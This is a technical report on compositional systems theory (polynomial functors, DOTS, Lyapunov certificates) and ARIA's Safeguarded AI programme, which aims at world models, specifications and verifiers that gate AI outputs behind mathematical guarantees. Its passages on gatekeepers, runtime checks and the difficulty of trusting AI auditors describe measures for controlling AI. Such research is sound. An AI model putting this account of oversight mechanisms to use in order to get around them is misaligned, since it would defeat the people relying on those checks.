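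To place two random systems side by side, Smithe multiplies their probabilities, so the systems change independently given their present states and inputs. That assumption would be wrong for two heaters that fail together in a power cut, unless the modeller includes the power supply as another system connected to both.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts its surroundings with a probabilistic model and chooses actions to reduce the gap between what it infers about the world and what it expects. Smithe's agent combines a random system with interface p, which models how the environment responds to actions, and a controller with interface [p, y], like the machines that answer calls in Aberlé's framework. The controller's states are beliefs, which are probability distributions over the model's states. It outputs a policy, which picks an action for each observation,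 and its update revises the belief. Connecting the system and the controller leaves no outside input, so the agent can simulate what would happen next. A proof about this simulation applies to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

In the standard version of active inference, every action is available in every state, and any sequence of actions counts as a policy. With a polynomial interface, the available actions depend on the position, so a computer can reject a policy that includes an unavailable action before the agent runs it. Smithe calls such policies "typed", by analogy with programming languages. For example, if a program accepts only "advance" while it is reading a file, a policy that sends a new request at that point would fail the check. If the interface comes from a category, a valid policy is a sequence of maps, each starting where the previous one ended.

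Type-checking cannot rule out an action that is available but harmful. To address this, Smithe proposes writing goals and constraints as formal predicates, which people could evaluate for an agent in different surroundings. A "manager" agent could pass such goals down to the agents below it. Smithe hopes this will help with the kind of verification that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims for. The proposal remains a sketch, because Smithe works out only one predicate-like structure, a starting distribution attached to a model, and does not present a verified agent.

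Smithe presented the 2024 text as an announcement of work in progress and promised a full paper soon, but none has appeared among Smithe's preprints. The closest later work is on inference. In *AutoBayes*, Smithe and Perin (2025) developed a framework for building probabilistic models from parts. It relies on a chain rule for Bayes' theorem, which makes it possible to reason backwards through a chain of random processes one step at a time.

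Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or hot, a sensor reads it correctly 90% of the time, and a radio link transmits the reading correctly 80% of the time. If the message is "hot", the reading was "hot" with probability 0.8, so the room is hot with probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. Applying Bayes' theorem to the sensor and link together gives the same answer. Smithe and Perin pair each model with a method for inferring its input from its output and call the pair a "Bayesian lens". If the inference methods are only approximate, the combined method still has the right structure, but its probabilities may be wrong.

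Smithe and Perin leave the implementation to future work. Their six listed contributions include neither typed policies nor goals as predicates, so the parts of the 2024 proposal most directly relevant to safety remain undeveloped.

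## World models for guaranteed-safe AI and ARIA's programme

The proof about the thermostat assumed that the window stays shut. A proof about a real building would need a model that includes the people who open the windows. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI want proofs of this kind for AI systems, so they need a mathematical model of whatever the system can affect.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose lead author is David Dalrymple, defines guaranteed-safe AI by three components. The world model describes how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. The specification states which behaviours are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the environment behaves like the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

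In the thermostat example, the controller corresponds to the AI system, and the room with its window is the world model. The specification requires the room to be hot from step 2 on, and the verifier checks the argument from the three local facts.

A world model doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. It should include every future effect that bears on the specification and, if possible, allow too many outcomes rather than too few. A modeller who doesn't know when people open the window can let it open at any step. This makes the model safer to rely on but weakens the guarantee, because the room could then stay cold forever and the claim about step 2 would be false.

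Modellers have to assemble large world models from parts. A model of a power grid, for example, would combine generators, control software, weather and demand, and no single group of specialists understands all of these. Building the model from parts also lets the verifier avoid checking every combination of the parts' states, and lets the modeller update one generator without redoing the rest.

### What ARIA wants from a modelling language

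The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying researchers to develop such a language through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, set out the requirements in a May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann points out that real systems mix digital control with continuous physical processes, and predictable software with random surroundings. Differential equations, Markov processes and other existing languages each suit some of these systems. Ammann argues that picking any one of them would limit the applications too early, and wants a common foundation in which people can express and combine them all.

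This language should allow state spaces that are continuous, infinite and even infinite-dimensional. Ammann's only restriction is that they be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the space. The real line qualifies because the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on cover it. The dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic, where "nondeterministic" means that several next states are possible but have no assigned probabilities.

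Ammann also wants the language to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where a modeller can give every outcome a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller has no grounds for a single number but may be able to give a range. Suppose the thermostat's unreliable heater warms the room with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 at each step. Starting from (off, cold) with the window shut, the probability that the room is hot at step 3 lies between 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, so the modeller could guarantee only the lower figure.

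Poly on sets meets only some of these requirements. It allows infinite state spaces, since the state set S can be the real numbers. But a plain set has no distance between its elements, so nothing in Poly expresses that a temperature changes smoothly or that nearby states behave alike. A Moore machine is also deterministic and moves in separate steps. A modeller can imitate nondeterminism with an extra input that nobody controls, and can approximate continuous time with short steps, but then has to bound the approximation error. Smithe's random systems add chance and continuous time.

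Poly also requires every connection to run from an output to an input. That suits a thermostat, but two components of an electrical circuit share a voltage at the point where they meet, and neither sends it to the other.

### From Poly to a general theory of systems

The double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) is a framework that covers many kinds of system. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) lists what a usable theory of systems has to specify, rather than settling what a system is. The list consists of the systems themselves, their interfaces, the interactions that connect interfaces, and the maps that compare one system with another.

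In the case closest to this report's examples, the interfaces are polynomials, the interactions are lenses and the systems are Moore machines. The new element is the maps between systems. For example, one map goes from the thermostat that counts how often it has switched on to the ordinary thermostat, and drops the count. A run of a system is also a map into that system from a clock, a machine whose state is the number of steps so far. It sends each number to the system's state at that step. A steady state is a map into the system from a machine with only one state. With the window shut, (off, hot) is a steady state of the combined thermostat and room.

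A map between systems includes a map between their interfaces that sends both outputs and inputs forward, whereas a lens sends inputs backward. DOTS therefore needs two kinds of arrow between interfaces, one for connecting systems and one for comparing them. A structure with two kinds of arrow is called a double category. The framework also specifies when maps between the parts of systems combine into a map between the whole systems.

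To go beyond deterministic steps, Libkind and Myers change what counts as a change of state. In a generalised Moore machine, a state s and an input lead to an element of T_sS, the collection of changes available in state s. If T_sS is simply S, the machine is the familiar lens from Sy^S to a polynomial. Other choices give other systems:

| A change in state s is | Resulting systems |
|---|---|
| a next state | ordinary Moore machines |
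| a set of possible next states | nondeterministic machines |
| a probability distribution over next states | random machines |
| a velocity at s | differential equations with inputs |

In the last case, the states form a smooth space rather than just a set, and the lenses consist of smooth enough functions. ARIA has funded separate work on Knightian uncertainty, including a project at Oxford on imprecise probability, which gives bounds instead of single probabilities.

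DOTS also covers systems that are not composed using lenses, such as Petri nets. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. In a model of a bicycle factory, one transition could take a frame and two wheels and produce a bicycle. To connect the factory to a supplier, the modeller glues their nets together at the place "wheels", which then belongs to both. Neither net has an output that the other receives. Libkind and Myers treat Petri nets composed this way as a different theory of systems with the same overall structure. Connecting a Petri net to a Moore machine still requires a translation between the two theories, and the framework includes recipes for constructing translations.

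DOTS and the people who work on it connect Poly to ARIA's programme. DOTS builds on the book that Myers wrote after he and Spivak divided their joint project. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its theory teams lists Myers as the leader of a project at Topos Research UK, with Spivak, Libkind, Owen Lynch and James Fairbanks as team members. The mathematician John Baez (2025) writes in *Category Theorists in AI* that Libkind, Myers and Lynch wrote the proposal. Corfield (2025), another researcher funded by ARIA, placed DOTS at the centre of the approach in the talk *Category-theoretic systems theory*.

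In the thesis, Ammann bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" and never mentions polynomial functors. ARIA is funding a more general theory, in which Poly's lenses are one way of connecting systems, and has not adopted Poly itself. The most direct use of polynomial functors for today's AI agents is in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which is not part of the programme. The paper uses them to model the interfaces of agents built on language models and to check safety properties of networks of such agents.

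### Composing proofs of stability

DOTS describes how systems fit together, but a safety guarantee also needs proofs that fit together. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, developed a method for this with ARIA funding. For an ordinary Moore machine, they choose a condition φ on states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs. The machine is certified if two statements hold for every state s and input a:

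- if φ(s) and α(a) hold, then φ holds in the next state;
- if φ(s) holds, then γ holds for the output at s.

A certified machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states as long as its inputs satisfy the assumption. For the room, φ can be "hot", α "the window is shut" and γ "the output is hot", which gives the holding guarantee from the thermostat proof.

The wiring also needs a certificate. The guarantees of the inner boxes, together with the assumption about the outer input, must imply the assumptions of the inner boxes. The inner guarantees must also imply the outer guarantee. In the thermostat example, the wiring passes the window position from the outer input straight to the room, so it is enough to assume that the outer input is "shut".

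Capucci and Myers observed that a certified machine is itself a Moore machine, in a category where every set comes with a chosen condition on its elements. Composing certificates is then the same operation as composing lenses. If a map of systems sends a detailed machine to a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler machine also gives one for the detailed machine, so the thermostat that counts needs no new proof. These certificates show that a system stays safe once it is safe, but not that a cold room warms up by step 2. Capucci and Myers leave more general claims about whole runs to future work.

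For differential equations, a Lyapunov function takes the place of φ. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it shrinks as the system settles, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction. For example, let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its normal value, and let a be the effect of draughts, with x′ = −x + a. The function x² has the rate of change −2x² + 2ax. Since 2ax is at most x² + a²,

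(x²)′ ≤ −x² + a².

So x² shrinks whenever the temperature difference is larger than the draught. If the draughts never exceed 1, the difference ends up close to 1 or below.

Now add a neighbouring room with temperature difference y, which the first room disturbs: y′ = −y + x. By the same argument, (y²)′ ≤ −y² + x². Adding the two inequalities gives

(x² + y²)′ ≤ a² − y²,

which isn't enough, because the term that pulled x back has cancelled. Counting the first room double solves the problem. For V = 2x² + y²,

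V′ ≤ 2a² − x² − y² ≤ 2a² − V/2,

so V is a Lyapunov function for both rooms together.

Capucci and Myers track this with a quantity they call slack, which measures how much the connection reduces the systems' tendency to settle. The connection cancels all of that tendency with the plain sum, but only half of it with the doubled version. Their theorem allows certificates to be combined along a wiring, but the user still has to check that some of the tendency remains. The combined certificate can also be looser than necessary. With draughts of at most 1, V eventually settles at about 4 or below, which limits y to about 2, while solving the equations directly limits it to 1.

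Lyapunov functions matter to ARIA because checking one is usually far easier than finding one. Ammann wants AI to do the search, for instance by training a neural network to serve as the function, while a small trusted program checks the result. If these certificates compose, the AI can search for them one part of the system at a time. Capucci and Myers provide the algebra for this but no software. Differential equations needed a separate construction because they didn't fit the general theorem.

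### How the programme changed

ARIA's original plan went well beyond a modelling language. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work inside a "gatekeeper", a system that releases results only with a mathematical guarantee. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, described the gatekeeper as a mathematical box for a powerful genie. He chose not to join the project, although it uses some of his mathematics.

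Many teams worked on theory at first, and Myers was supposed to integrate their results. In November 2025, during a meeting of 60 participants in Edinburgh, Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could now do what they liked. The remaining parts were software for programming with category theory, DOTS, and example applications. He based this on conversations with participants and apologised in advance for errors. Teams that left the main project did not always lose their funding, since ARIA's *Funded projects* page still marked at least eleven theory projects as active in September 2026, including Myers's, and at least seven as closed.

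Later that November, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning track. It had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary AI capabilities, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* archive. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of these capabilities anyway. The money went to the mathematical tools instead.

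ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications to physical infrastructure and moved the focus to cybersecurity. In April 2026 Dalrymple stepped down as director and became a technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, partly because, according to her thesis, international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

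This shift could make Poly's limits matter less at first. Polynomial interfaces describe software well because it runs in discrete steps and a program's available inputs often depend on its state. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems. But programs on different computers don't run in step with each other, and Ammann wants to move on to physical systems as the tools mature.

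The programme's main theoretical document is a thesis of about 300 pages by Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others. Baez gave its deadline as September 2026, and in July Dalrymple still expected it in September. ARIA's September list of projects described a "dissertation-length" definition of the languages as an intended output, but ARIA had used that wording for years. It is unclear whether the thesis has since come out.

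The Topos Institute demonstrated CatColab, its tool for building and combining formal models, at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025. Developers have also begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs while many people or AI agents build them together, and plan to let it exchange results with the proof assistant Lean. But in July 2026 Dalrymple said there was not yet a tool for large-scale world modelling that anyone could try. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

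### Doubts about world models

In a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, Nathan Labenz objected to Dalrymple that a proof about a world model seems to move the doubt from the AI system to the model. Dalrymple answered that good scientific theories are simple, unlike good engineering designs. A computer chip has billions of components, but the laws that govern it are short enough for scientists to examine. A proof that a power grid is safe might be too long for anyone to understand, but a computer could check it, and people would have to trust only the scientific assumptions it rests on. Undiscovered physics might overturn those assumptions, but Dalrymple thinks this unlikely at the scale of infrastructure, because physicists have already tested their theories far beyond that scale.

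He also stressed that a world model of this kind isn't a simulator. It's possible to prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1% without predicting the weather fifteen years ahead. Neural networks can help with the calculations by proposing solutions, since a computer can check how closely each one satisfies a known equation. That check is less conclusive for turbulent flows, where a small mismatch can grow into a large error.

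Dalrymple's answer is persuasive for the laws of physics, but a world model needs more than laws. A model of a power grid also has to record which lines, switches and programs the grid contains, which are part of the engineering that Dalrymple calls complicated. There is also no simple law for when people open windows. Ammann's thesis includes a partial safeguard that compares incoming observations with the model while the system runs and flags any that don't fit. This can reveal a wrong assumption once its effects show up in the data, which may be too late to prevent some accidents.

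Another objection is the amount of work involved. *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a March 2024 post on the CyberCat Institute's blog, called building a world model by hand "an absolutely monumental task of industrial-scale ontology". It favoured having AI systems learn their world models, using methods with proven accuracy. One of ARIA's own projects illustrates the effort: the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals to model biopharmaceutical supply chains.

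Dalrymple expects that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to audit the models, with help from AI. Ammann likewise wants AI agents to draft models and proofs while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. This is more realistic now than in 2024, because AI agents have become much better at writing formal material. Learned world models would save more of this labour, but as the CyberCat post acknowledges, they don't remove the doubt about accuracy. People would also find them harder to inspect than written assumptions.

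AI assistance makes drafting take less work than auditing, so auditing is likely to become the bottleneck. If people also use AI to audit, they need some reason to trust its judgement about which assumptions are wrong. Ammann lists the reliability of AI systems among the programme's open questions.
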